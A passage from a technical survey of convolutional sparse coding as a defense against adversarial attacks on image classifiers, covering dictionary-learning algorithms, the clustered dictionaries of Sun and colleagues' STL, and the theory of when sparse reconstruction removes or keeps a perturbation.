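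The filters therefore depend on where the search starts, and alternation may miss the best set. In Bristow and Lucey's experience, repeated runs reach minima of comparable quality, although the filters differ slightly. Retraining the STL on the same photographs can produce a different transformation $T$, so a classifier trained on rebuilt images should be used with the same filters that rebuilt them.

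### What the Fourier domain saves

Convolution gives the same result in either order, so a program can treat the codes as a known matrix and the filters as the unknown vector. The filter step is then a least-squares problem with a limit on the filters' length.

Convolving an image of $N$ pixels with a filter of $M$ pixels directly takes about $NM$ multiplications. With Fourier transforms, the number of multiplications grows only as $N\log N$, but the saving is modest for filters of 8 by 8 pixels. Fourier transforms save more by allowing the equations to be solved separately at each frequency, as in the code step. For images of 256 by 256 pixels and 64 filters, this turns one system with 4.2 million unknowns into 65,536 systems with 64 unknowns each.

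The filter step is still harder than the code step. Fourier transforms need filters padded to the size of the image, so the program has to set everything outside the 8 by 8 window back to zero. The images also share the filters, whereas each image has its own code. For a grayscale image, the code step has one outer product $aa^H$ at each frequency, which the Sherman–Morrison formula handles directly. In the filter step, the matrix at each frequency contains one outer product per training image. The formula can be applied once per image, but Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg note that the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of images.

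The consensus method avoids this by giving each block of training images its own copy of the filters and forcing the copies to agree. For block $i$, let $Z_i$ be the matrix built from its codes and $d^{(i)}$ its copy of all the filters. One round is

$$\begin{aligned}
d^{(i)} &\leftarrow \arg\min_{d}\;\tfrac12\|x_i-Z_i d\|_2^2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|d-g+h^{(i)}\|_2^2 \quad\text{for every block},\\
g &\leftarrow P\big(\text{the average of all } d^{(i)}+h^{(i)}\big),\\
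h^{(i)} &\leftarrow h^{(i)}+d^{(i)}-g .
\end{aligned}$$

$P$ crops each filter to its window and scales it down if its norm exceeds 1. The shared filters are $g$, and $h^{(i)}$ is the running sum of the differences between block $i$'s filters and $g$. The blocks interact only through the average, so separate computers can process them in parallel. If each block is a single grayscale image, the fast Sherman–Morrison solution applies again.

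### How the methods developed

Grosse and colleagues published a full algorithm for convolutional sparse coding in 2007, including a filter step in the Fourier domain. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, renewed interest by stacking convolutional decompositions in layers to find image features more complex than edges, again without labels. Their method computed convolutions pixel by pixel, which took a lot of computation. In 2013 Bristow, Eriksson and Lucey combined ADMM with the Fourier transform. Kong and Fowlkes, in *Fast Convolutional Sparse Coding (FCSC)*, added implementation details and corrected some errors in their paper. Wohlberg contributed the exact solution for the code step in 2014.

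*Fast and Flexible Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Heide, Heidrich and Wetzstein, 2015) reported faster convergence and better solutions than earlier solvers. Its method also handles image borders properly and can learn from incomplete images. Formulas in a later paper, *Consensus Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Choudhury, Swanson and colleagues, 2017), indicate that the speed came from solving the linear systems with less computation. The 2013 method needs computation proportional to the cube of the number of filters for every image in every inner iteration, while Heide's needs that much only once per round and an amount proportional to the square thereafter. With 64 filters, ten images and ten inner iterations, this reduces the computation for the linear systems by a factor of about 88.

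Memory was the next obstacle, because the program has to store a feature map for every filter and every training image. With 64 filters, the codes of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain 3.3 billion numbers, or 13 gigabytes at four bytes each, and ADMM keeps three such arrays. Choudhury and colleagues used consensus to split the data into blocks that fit in memory. On 500 images of 100 by 100 pixels, Heide's method took 1,531 seconds, while theirs took 83 seconds with ten parallel workers and 29 with fifty. With 1,000 images, Heide's method ran out of memory, and theirs finished in 36 seconds with fifty workers. The whole problem is not convex, so the convergence to a global solution that they describe as guaranteed can hold only for each half of the alternation.

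Choudhury and colleagues also learned 100 filters of 11 by 11 pixels from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, at least ten times as many images as earlier methods could handle. These filters reconstructed images better than filters learned from a small set of fruit pictures. Some look like noise. This does no harm in the researchers' applications, but a noise-like filter in a defense could help rebuild a perturbation.

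Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg made the most careful comparison of methods. They learned 64 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the same number and size as in the STL, from sets of 5 to 40 grayscale photographs with $\lambda=0.1$, and tuned each method separately. Parallel consensus was the fastest overall, and the fastest non-parallel method used FISTA for the filter step. ADMM has an advantage in the code step because it solves the linear systems there with very little computation, but most of this advantage disappears in the filter step. Bristow and Lucey had earlier found accelerated gradient steps no faster than ordinary ones for filters. However, Bristow and Lucey searched for a safe step size at every iteration, which requires extra convolutions, whereas Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg fixed the step size in advance after a grid search.

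Several of their other findings are useful to anyone who wants to train a dictionary:

- One iteration of the code step followed by one of the filter step is enough before switching, provided that the program passes on the copies that have been through the threshold or through $P$. Passing on the other copies tends to be unstable.
- Filters learned from 40 images coded 20 unseen test images better than filters learned from 20. The value of the objective in training was a good guide to its value on the test images.
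- Heide's published program converged very slowly on training sets of even moderate size.
- Papyan, Romano and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Dictionary Learning via Local Processing*, replaced the Fourier transform with operations on small patches. Their method needed few iterations but more time than the leaders, and its filters did less well on the test images.

Like many researchers, Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg removed the slowly varying part of each photograph before training, so that the filters had to represent only the detail. Sun and colleagues do not mention this step. If they skipped it, their filters also have to represent broad areas of brightness, so the number and size of filters that suit one procedure may not suit the other.

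### Methods since 2023

Recent work keeps the alternation and mostly changes the solver inside each step. *An Efficient Approximate Method for Online Convolutional Dictionary Learning* (2023) updates the filters as images arrive, without holding the whole collection in memory. With 64 filters, it reached objective values comparable to those of other online methods in much less training time. Its filters look smoother than those from consensus ADMM. Sun and colleagues consider smooth filters an advantage for a defense, but nobody appears to have tested these filters against attacks.

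*Efficient Chambolle-Pock based algorithms for Convoltional sparse representation* replaces ADMM in both steps with a method that has no penalty parameter $\rho$ to tune. Each iteration is faster, but when learning 64 filters of 8 by 8 pixels from ten images, the method needed 800 iterations to produce filters as clear as those of ADMM after 150. *RoseCDL* (2025) discards the stretches of data that the model fits worst, so that rare events do not distort the filters, and uses the result to detect anomalies.

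The same scheme is still used in ordinary, non-convolutional dictionary learning. *The Multi-Block DC Function Class* (2026) alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary, and after each dictionary update it rescales any atom longer than 1 to length 1. *Learned Dictionaries with Total Variation and Non-Negativity for Single-Cell Microscopy* (2026) requires the atoms to be mutually orthogonal, which gives each dictionary update an exact solution. Such a dictionary cannot be overcomplete, unlike the dictionaries used for sparse coding of natural images.

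*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) uses a learned dictionary inside the classifier. It treats the output of a convolutional layer as a sparse code from which the dictionary can rebuild the layer's input. The STL codes only the input image and does not change the classifier's architecture.

### How the STL builds its quasi-natural image space

Sun and colleagues learn their filters with the consensus method of Choudhury and colleagues. By default they use 64 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and $\lambda=0.2$. One version of the STL has a single dictionary for all images, while the full version has a separate dictionary of 64 filters for each cluster of similar images. The quasi-natural image space is everything that any of the full version's dictionaries can produce from a sparse code.

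They use clusters because, they argue, natural images vary too much for one small dictionary to rebuild them all well, while a large dictionary would also rebuild images that are not natural, including perturbations. The six-sample example can illustrate the problem with a large dictionary. Suppose the input is a faint ripple, $(0,\,0.25,\,-0.25,\,0,\,0,\,0)$. With the filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ alone and $\lambda=0.2$, no inner product exceeds 0.18, so every code entry is zero and the ripple disappears. If the dictionary also contains $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, that filter's inner product with the ripple is 0.354, which gives a code entry of 0.154, and the reconstruction keeps 43% of the ripple.

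A dictionary of 64 filters can already reproduce any image if the code is dense enough, so Sun and colleagues can't be quite right that the problem with a large dictionary is that it spans too large a space. Extra filters matter because they often lower the minimum objective for an image, and never raise it, whether or not the image is natural. A dictionary helps the defense only if this minimum is low for scenes and high for perturbations. Keeping the dictionary small is one way to achieve that. Clustering might be another, if cars and birds need different filters and neither group needs the other's.

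To form the clusters, Sun and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They shrink the training images to 32 by 32 pixels and train a denoising autoencoder on them. This is a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of features and restores the picture from the list. Training includes copies with added Gaussian noise, so that the features change little when the input is noisy.
2. They group the training images by their features with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centers and moves each center to the average of its points until the groups settle. They use 4 clusters for CIFAR-10, 4 for ImageNet-10 and 10 for ImageNet. ImageNet-10 is their own selection of ten broad classes from ImageNet, with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images in each.
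3. They learn one dictionary from the images in each cluster.

A new image, clean or attacked, first goes through the autoencoder. The program finds the training images with the most similar features and assigns the new image to a cluster by a vote among them. The STL then computes the sparse code with that cluster's dictionary and rebuilds the image at full size.

The scheme works only if an image and its attacked version usually fall in the same cluster, since otherwise it would rebuild them with different filters. Sun and colleagues report that the two usually have similar autoencoder features, but they don't report how often the vote changes. Gaussian noise is also a mild substitute for an attack, and an attacker who knows the scheme could target the vote.

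### Whether the filters stay fixed for each input

Sun and colleagues describe the STL inconsistently, which affects anyone who tries to reproduce it. In the caption to the diagram of their method, they write that they select the cluster's dictionary and then "jointly optimize the sparse feature maps and filters". In the main text, they learn the filters from clean images and keep them fixed, computing only the feature maps for each input. They also call the STL's output the solution of a non-convex problem. This fits the caption, but the problem is convex when the filters are fixed, as they state elsewhere in the paper.

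The defense makes sense only if the filters are fixed. A 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image divides into 16 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. If the program could adapt its 64 filters to one input, it could turn 16 of them into copies of these tiles, scaled to length 1, and rebuild the image with 16 code entries. A tile with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has length 6.9, so the threshold of 0.2 would remove only 3% of it. The code would be extremely sparse, but the rebuilt image would contain the perturbation almost intact. The caption may describe training, when the program does update both filters and codes.

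### What clustering gained

Sun and colleagues tested both versions of the STL with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, retrained on rebuilt images. The table shows the accuracy with clusters minus the accuracy with a single dictionary, in percentage points. All the attacks are uninformed.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10, 64 by 64 pixels | ImageNet-10, 128 by 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
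| Clean | +0.09 | −0.17 | −0.63 |
| FGSM, relative size 0.08 | +0.52 | +2.39 | +2.19 |
| FGSM, relative size 0.04 | −0.17 | +0.36 | +0.48 |
| BIM | +0.49 | −0.61 | +0.65 |
| DeepFool | +0.52 | +0.58 | −0.66 |
| CW | +0.24 | +0.64 | −0.28 |

Clustering helped in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and the average gain is 0.4 points. Most of that comes from two gains, of 2.39 and 2.19 points, under the larger FGSM perturbation on ImageNet-10. Without them, the average falls to 0.1. Chance could account for much of the rest. An accuracy of about 80% measured on 20,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points if their errors are independent. Only the two largest gains are well outside that range. Sun and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much accuracy varies when only the random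 start changes.

Clusters should help most on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues give no single-dictionary result there for a retrained classifier, but they compare the two versions in front of ResNet-50, another standard classifier, trained only on ordinary photographs. Using ten clusters raised its accuracy in all six tests, by 1.9 points on clean images and by 0.2 to 2.4 points under attack. These gains are more consistent than those on the smaller collections, but the clustered version also had 640 filters in total, compared with 64 in the single dictionary. A fuller test would include a single dictionary of 640 filters and a version with ten dictionaries learned from random groups of images, to separate the effect of grouping similar images from that of having more filters.

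## Why reconstruction from a sparse code can remove a perturbation

Reconstructing an image from its sparse code removes some perturbations completely and leaves others untouched. The six-sample example shows both outcomes. With the filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda=0.2$, reconstruction turns the unperturbed signal $x=(0,3,3,0,0,0)$ into $T(x)=(0,\,2.859,\,2.859,\,0,\,0,\,0)$. The table shows how reconstruction affects three perturbations of $x$, none of which changes any sample by more than 0.1.

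| Perturbation | Values | L2 length | L2 length after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.245 | 0 |
| Separate | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 | 0 |
| Aligned | (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.141 | 0.141 |

The alternating perturbation is orthogonal to every shifted filter, because any two neighboring samples contain +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel. The best code depends on the signal only through its inner products with the shifted filters, so the perturbation does not change the code.

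The separate perturbation resembles the filter but is too faint to appear in the code. Its inner products with the filter are 0.071 at position 4 and 0.141 at position 5, both below the threshold of 0.2, so those code entries stay at zero. If its height were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the inner product at position 5 would be 0.212, and the code entry there would be 0.012.

The aligned perturbation raises the inner product at position 2 from 4.243 to 4.384. The threshold subtracts 0.2 as before, so the code entry rises from 4.043 to 4.184. The rebuilt height rises from 2.859 to 2.959, so the reconstruction keeps the full 0.1 of the perturbation. This perturbation has the same shape and length as the separate one. The only difference is that it lies where the signal already uses the filter. In a photograph, such places include edges and textures, which a classifier is likely to rely on.

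### How much survives in general

Suppose a perturbation $\eta$ is small enough that the same code entries stay active with the same signs. Let $D_A$ contain the active shifted filters, assumed linearly independent, let $s$ list the signs of their entries, and let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that these filters span. Solving the objective for the active entries gives

$$T(x)=Px-\lambda D_A(D_A^\top D_A)^{-1}s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T(x+\eta)-T(x)=P\eta .$$

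The shrinkage term is the same for the clean and perturbed inputs, so it cancels when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. The reconstructed image therefore keeps exactly the part of the perturbation that lies in the active subspace.

Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so a fixed $k$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of the noise's energy, or squared length. For 300 active filters and 3,072 pixel values, that is 10% of the energy and 31% of the length. For the 1,275 active entries that Kasenbacher and colleagues counted for CIFAR-10 images, it is up to 42% of the energy and 64% of the length.

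An attacker can do better than random noise by aiming inside the subspace. Consider again a classifier with a linear score $w^\top x$, and suppose that $w$ is no better aligned with the active subspace than a random vector. An uninformed attacker pushes the image along $w$. With 300 active filters, rebuilding reduces the resulting change in the score to 10% of its original size. An informed attacker pushes along $Pw$ instead. Rebuilding then removes none of the perturbation, and the score changes by 31% of what a push of the same length along $w$ would achieve without the defense. By this estimate, the defense means that the informed attacker needs a perturbation about three times as long, and the uninformed attacker one ten times as long. Both figures probably overstate the protection, because a classifier trained on photographs is likely to respond to edges and textures more than a random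 vector would.

A larger perturbation can switch entries on or off, and then the formula no longer holds. One limit remains. The discarded part $x-T(x)$ is the projection of $x$ onto a convex set, and a standard result about such projections gives

$$\|T(x+\eta)-T(x)\|_2\le\|\eta\|_2$$

for every image and every perturbation, provided that the solver converges and uses the soft threshold. Rebuilding thus never lengthens a perturbation, but it need not shorten one either, as the aligned case shows. Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the image, the dictionary or the classifier.

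### When the code itself is stable

Papyan and colleagues proved a stability theorem for CSC in the second part of *Working Locally Thinking Globally*. It limits how far the computed code can be from the true one, on the assumption that the clean signal is exactly $Dz$ for some sparse code $z$. The theorem depends on two quantities:

- The mutual coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different normalized dictionary elements, shifted copies included.
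- The local size $\epsilon_L$ is the greatest L2 length that the perturbation has within any window the size of a filter.

Suppose the filters overlapping any one window have fewer than $\frac13(1+1/\mu)$ nonzero entries between them, and $\lambda=4\epsilon_L$. Then every entry that is zero in the true code is also zero in the computed code, and every computed entry is within $7.5\,\epsilon_L$ of its true value. The solver therefore finds every true entry larger than $7.5\,\epsilon_L$.

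The theorem makes no assumption about the direction of the perturbation, so it holds for adversarial perturbations as well as for noise. It also limits the number of nonzero entries locally. Earlier theorems limited the total number for the whole signal, and that limit did not grow with the signal's length, so they were too restrictive to be useful for images.

The theorem imposes a strict condition on coherence. In the six-sample example, neighboring copies of the filter have an inner product of 0.5, so the code must have fewer than $\frac13(1+2)=1$ nonzero entries, and the theorem covers only a blank signal. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem to codes whose entries switch on in groups, and reduced the constants 4 and 7.5 to 3 and 6. This version allows one nonzero entry here, just enough to include the example, but only for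 perturbations with a local size of at most 0.067. All three perturbations in the table have a local size of 0.141, so it does not cover them.

Papyan and colleagues ran their experiment on synthetic signals of 640 samples, with filters of 64 samples and a coherence of 0.09. The theorem allows four nonzero entries per neighborhood in this setting, but the solver found the right entries until there were about 20. Because the noise was Gaussian, the experiment does not show how well the method would work between 4 and 20 entries against an attacker who looks for the worst direction in which to perturb the signal.

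The theorem also guarantees little for perturbations as large as those used in attacks. A window of 8 by 8 pixels in three colors contains 192 values, so an attack that changes each value by 0.031 has a local size of $0.031\times\sqrt{192}\approx0.43$. Extended to color, the theorem then requires $\lambda=1.7$ and allows an error of up to 3.2 in every code entry. A window with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has length 6.9, so errors of that size could erase much of the picture. With the STL's $\lambda$ of 0.2 and pixels between 0 and 1, the theorem covers a local size of at most 0.05, about a ninth of the attack's. Determining whether photographs meet the condition on nonzero entries would also require measuring learned dictionaries.

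### From a stable code to a stable label

A stable code is useful if the classifier reads it with some room for error. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*, worked this out for a linear classifier with weights $w$ that takes the code, instead of a rebuilt image, as its input. An error $e$ in the code changes the score by at most $\|w\|_2\|e\|_2$. They first consider an ideal solver that finds the sparsest code within distance $\epsilon$ of the input, where $\epsilon$ is also the limit on the perturbation's length. Its code differs from the true one by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, where $\delta$ measures how far sparse combinations of filters are from behaving like combinations of orthogonal ones. With two classes, the label is therefore safe if

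$$\frac{2\epsilon\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}<M,$$

where the margin $M$ is the distance of the clean score from the value at which the label changes.

They then analyze practical solvers with several layers, each coding the output of the one before. In layered thresholding, each layer computes the inner products with its filters and applies a threshold once, as in an ordinary convolutional network. In layered basis pursuit, each layer solves the full sparse coding problem. The six-sample signal illustrates the difference within one layer. A single threshold gives the code $(1.92,\,4.04,\,1.92,\,0,\,0)$, which has three active entries although one is enough. If an attacker raises the first sample from 0 to 0.1, the first entry rises by 0.07. With basis pursuit, the first entry stays at zero after the same change, because the part of the signal not explained by entry 2 has an inner product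 of only 0.171 with the filter at position 1.

The guarantee for layered thresholding weakens when some entries of the true code are much larger than others, while the guarantee for basis pursuit doesn't depend on their relative sizes. Both weaken with depth. For basis pursuit, each layer multiplies the bound on the error by 7.5 times the square root of the number of nonzero entries in a window. With four such entries at each layer, the bound grows by a factor of 15 per layer, or 3,375 over three layers.

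Romano and colleagues tested thresholding and basis pursuit against FGSM. On synthetic data from a dictionary of 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, the two methods performed almost equally well. With 150 atoms, the coherence was so high that the theorem for thresholding gave no guarantee, and basis pursuit was clearly more accurate under attack. It was also more accurate on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They acknowledge that the theorems' assumptions do not hold for those images. Each network also learned its own filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the solver, and the one-step FGSM is a mild test. The theorems do not apply directly to the STL, because it sends a reconstructed image through a deep network that may be far more sensitive than a linear score.

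Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, dropped the assumption that the clean image has an exact sparse code. They rely instead on the encoder gap $\tau_s$, which a program can measure on any image. For each code entry, they subtract from $\lambda$ the absolute inner product between its shifted filter and the residual. The difference is zero for an active entry and measures how far an inactive entry is from becoming active. The encoder gap is the $(s+1)$th smallest of these differences. In the six-sample example, the differences for positions 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so $\tau_1=0.1$ and $\tau_3=0.2$.

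With several classes and a linear classifier on the code, Sulam and colleagues proved that no perturbation can change the label if

$$\|\eta\|_2\le\min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\;\frac{M\sqrt{1-\delta_s}}{c}\right\}.$$

Here $M$ is the margin over the best competing class, $c$ is the greatest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, and $\delta_s$ measures how far combinations of $s$ filters depart from orthogonality. Under the first limit, the clean and attacked codes together use at most $s$ entries. The second keeps the change in those entries too small to alter which class scores highest. A user can choose any $s$, but a larger $s$ that increases the gap usually also increases $\delta_s$. In the example, going from one entry to three doubles the gap and raises $\delta_s$ from 0 to 0.71.

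No entry can be farther than $\lambda$ from switching on, so the certified radius is at most $\lambda/2$, or 0.1 when $\lambda=0.2$. That is a considerable change for the inputs Sulam and colleagues use, which they scale to length at most 1. But the CIFAR-10 image in the first section has length 27.7, so a perturbation of relative size 0.04 has length 1.1, which is 11 times this limit. The factor of one half seems to come from the proof. The discarded part of an image never moves farther than the image does, so an entry whose distance from switching on exceeds $\|\eta\|_2$ must stay off. This argument would raise the limit to $\lambda$, which is still less than a fifth of the perturbation's length.

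In a synthetic test with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, PGD changed no label within the certified radius. On 200 MNIST images, a model with 256 atoms had certified accuracy comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of their predicted labels. Smoothing takes a lot of computation and has a small chance of certifying wrongly (0.01% in the experiment), while the sparse coding certificate is deterministic and quick to compute. Sulam and colleagues warn that the conditions on coherence may become too strict to meet for convolutional dictionaries, where a filter shifted by one pixel often looks much like the original.

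A simpler certificate comes from a different kind of sparsity. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, replace the image by its inner products with 100 to 200 sparse principal components, each of which has nonzero weights on about 5% of the pixels. The components are sparse, but the list of inner products is not, and no threshold removes faint ones. For a linear classifier with weights $u$ on this list, let the rows of $W$ be the components. A perturbation that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ cannot change the label if

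$$M>\epsilon\,\|W^\top u\|_1 .$$

The right-hand side is the same sum of absolute values that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, and it tends to be smaller if the weights are nonzero at only a few pixels. For a limit on L2 length, the L2 norm replaces this sum. The certificate is exact for a linear classifier, but it doesn't show whether sparse components also reduce the margin. For nonlinear classifiers, the theory gives only an upper limit on sensitivity.

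Steunou and colleagues ran their experiments with a small nonlinear network, to which the exact certificate does not apply. On MNIST, FGSM with a limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary principal components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At a limit of 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. Sparse components also did better at distinguishing airplanes from frogs in grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures, under attacks that included 40 steps of PGD. Their advantage was slight against an attack that used only the network's outputs.

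### How competition changes the direction of an attack

In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) give a geometric account of why sparse coding might resist attacks. They study the set of inputs that give one unit the same output in LCA, the solver whose units suppress one another. In an ordinary layer, a unit's output depends only on the inner product between the input and its filter. The inputs with equal output therefore form flat surfaces perpendicular to the filter, and an attack that follows the gradient moves parallel to the filter for every image.

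When units compete, the surfaces bend away from the origin. Paiton and colleagues measured this for 100 units, in 600 two-dimensional slices of image space per unit, and found such bending in nearly all slices relevant to the data. More overcomplete dictionaries produced more bending. An attack perpendicular to such a surface first moves toward the filter, suppressing whatever else is in the picture, and then along the filter.

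In the six-sample filter example, suppose the input activates entries 1 and 2. The gradient of entry 2 is then $(-0.47,\,0.47,\,0.94,\,0,\,0,\,0)$, so an attack that raises entry 2 also lowers the first sample, which only entry 1's copy of the filter covers. Once entry 1 has switched off, the gradient becomes $(0,\,0.71,\,0.71,\,0,\,0,\,0)$, as it would be without competition, and the perturbation looks more like the pattern that the code must represent. While both entries are active, however, the gradient has length 1.15 instead of 1, so competition makes entry 2 slightly more sensitive to a well-aimed change. Bent surfaces alone therefore do not guarantee that an attacker needs a larger perturbation.

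To test the effect, Paiton and colleagues compared networks with and without an LCA first layer on MNIST and on cropped grayscale CIFAR-10 images. The networks had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy. The attack had no size limit and continued until the network gave a chosen wrong label with 90% confidence. In all but one comparison of two-layer networks, the attack needed a larger average change when the first layer was an LCA. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST the changes visibly resembled the target digit, but on CIFAR-10 their meaning was unclear. Because the attack aimed for high confidence, the results do not show the smallest change that would produce a wrong label.

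### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

A common explanation for why defenses that filter the input work is that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, which varies rapidly between neighboring pixels, while natural images vary mostly at low frequencies. The alternating perturbation is exactly this kind of noise.

Several experiments partly support this explanation. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on ordinarily trained networks produce perturbations with relatively more high-frequency content, and that adversarial training shifts them toward low frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Removing middle and high frequencies changed the model's features abruptly for attacked images, but hardly changed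 them for clean or randomly noisy ones. Attacks restricted to low frequencies were inefficient.

Other experiments contradict the general claim. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used PGD confined to one part of the spectrum to attack models that answer questions about images. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the low-frequency attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples and the high-frequency attack on 82%. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks sensitive at both ends of the spectrum, and concluded that a perturbation's frequencies depend on both the dataset and the network. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 network. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial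 Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets to analyze two attacks on four networks and three datasets. The perturbations fell mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency band, and none of the wavelets tested could fully separate them from the image.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) traces the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise partly to the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defenses. That success is weak evidence because there is no fair way to run the converse test. Removing low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object. High frequencies carry useful information too. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies, and the networks reached 50% accuracy even though people could hardly see the images. A high-frequency perturbation may therefore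 alter information that the classifier legitimately uses.

On balance, high-frequency content is common in perturbations from standard attacks on standard networks, but attacks do not require it. What a sparse code removes also depends on the strength of the variation, not only its frequency. Learned filters include fine edges, so reconstruction keeps rapid variation where an edge is strong. It can also remove faint, slow variation, as it does with the separate perturbation.

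How the changes add up within a filter matters more. Suppose the filters are 8 by 8 pixels with length 1, and a plain area of a color image activates none of them. If an attacker changes every value by 0.031 with random signs, the inner product with any one filter is typically about 0.031, far below a threshold of 0.2. If the attacker raises every value in one window by 0.031 and the dictionary contains a uniform filter, the inner product is 0.43. Subtracting the threshold leaves a code entry of 0.23, so the rebuilt window keeps 53% of the change. If the uniform filter was already active there, the rebuilt window keeps the whole change.

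### Do perturbations leave the set of natural images?

In the off-manifold explanation, natural images occupy a low-dimensional set, or manifold, in the space of all images, and an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off this manifold into regions where the classifier has learned nothing useful. If this is right, a defense only needs to move the image back onto the manifold.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the dimension of the set of natural images of a class with that of the set of all images a network confidently assigns to the class. To sample the second set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was 90% confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about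 10 to 20. If a network's region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to some point in that region. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust.

The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect the starting points, since random noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions and a short path changes little of that variation. Still, the result shows that a network will confidently label many images that look like noise to people. This supports the idea of restricting what a classifier sees.

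Attacks may not always have to leave the set of natural images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that works through a generative image model, whose decoder turns compact descriptions into pictures. Its perturbations are smooth and concentrated at low frequencies, and they transfer well between networks. A picture from a decoder is not necessarily natural, but these perturbations are far from the unstructured noise expected under the off-manifold account.

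Input dimension is also only a partial explanation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that vulnerability increases with the number of input dimensions, but that real data violate key assumptions of the geometric theories that predict this increase. The paper does not settle how geometry, the distribution of real images and the network's architecture combine to affect vulnerability.

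Even if every successful attack moved the image out of the natural set, $T$ would not reliably restore the original image. Sparse coding selects images that can be built from a few filters, and a wrong image can meet that condition as well as the original. For example, the aligned perturbation changes a signal from 4.243 times one filter to 4.384 times the same filter. Both signals need only one code entry, so sparsity does not favor the original.

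## Checking how well the model fits natural images

A defense built on CSC needs the model to describe clean photographs well. Bristow and Lucey give a reason to expect this. The statistics of natural scenes do not depend on position, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them. Filters that can be placed anywhere suit such images, and they are more varied than atoms learned from separate patches. However, Simon and Elad (2019) tried to explain in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* why CSC removes noise from photographs so poorly, and argued that the shifted copies of each filter also cause problems.

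### Smooth filters resemble their own shifted copies

Natural images are mostly smooth, with occasional texture, so a sparse code for them needs smooth filters. But a smooth filter hardly changes when shifted by one pixel. Its inner product with the shifted copy is therefore large, which makes the mutual coherence $\mu$ of the dictionary high.

In the first part of *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, Papyan and colleagues proved what low coherence guarantees for a noiseless image. Take any window the size of a filter, and count the nonzero entries whose filters overlap it. If every such neighborhood contains fewer than

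$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

nonzero entries, no other code of the image is as sparse by this local measure. Minimizing the sum of absolute values, with exact reconstruction required, then finds that code.

With $\mu=0.1$ the limit is 5.5, so a neighborhood may contain at most 5 active entries. A constant filter of 8 by 8 pixels, each with the value 1/8, overlaps a copy of itself shifted by one pixel in 56 of 64 pixels, so their inner product is $56/64=0.875$. This lowers the limit to 1.07, which allows only one active entry.

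One active entry per neighborhood is too few even for a clear sky. Copies of the constant filter placed edge to edge, 8 pixels apart, cover a flat region exactly, but up to four of them fall inside each neighborhood of 15 by 15 positions. If only one is allowed, the copies can cover at most 64 of every 225 pixels, or 28%. The code of a flat region is also ambiguous, because sliding the whole grid of copies by up to 7 pixels in each direction gives 64 codes with the same picture and the same penalty. This helps explain why Rey-Otero and colleagues got different codes from two shifted crops of one photograph, with active entries that followed a grid pattern in smooth regions.

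The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary that violates it may still work. Papyan and colleagues describe the limit as far from tight. An ambiguous code also does not by itself harm the STL, because the STL uses only the reconstructed image, and all codes that minimize its objective give the same image.

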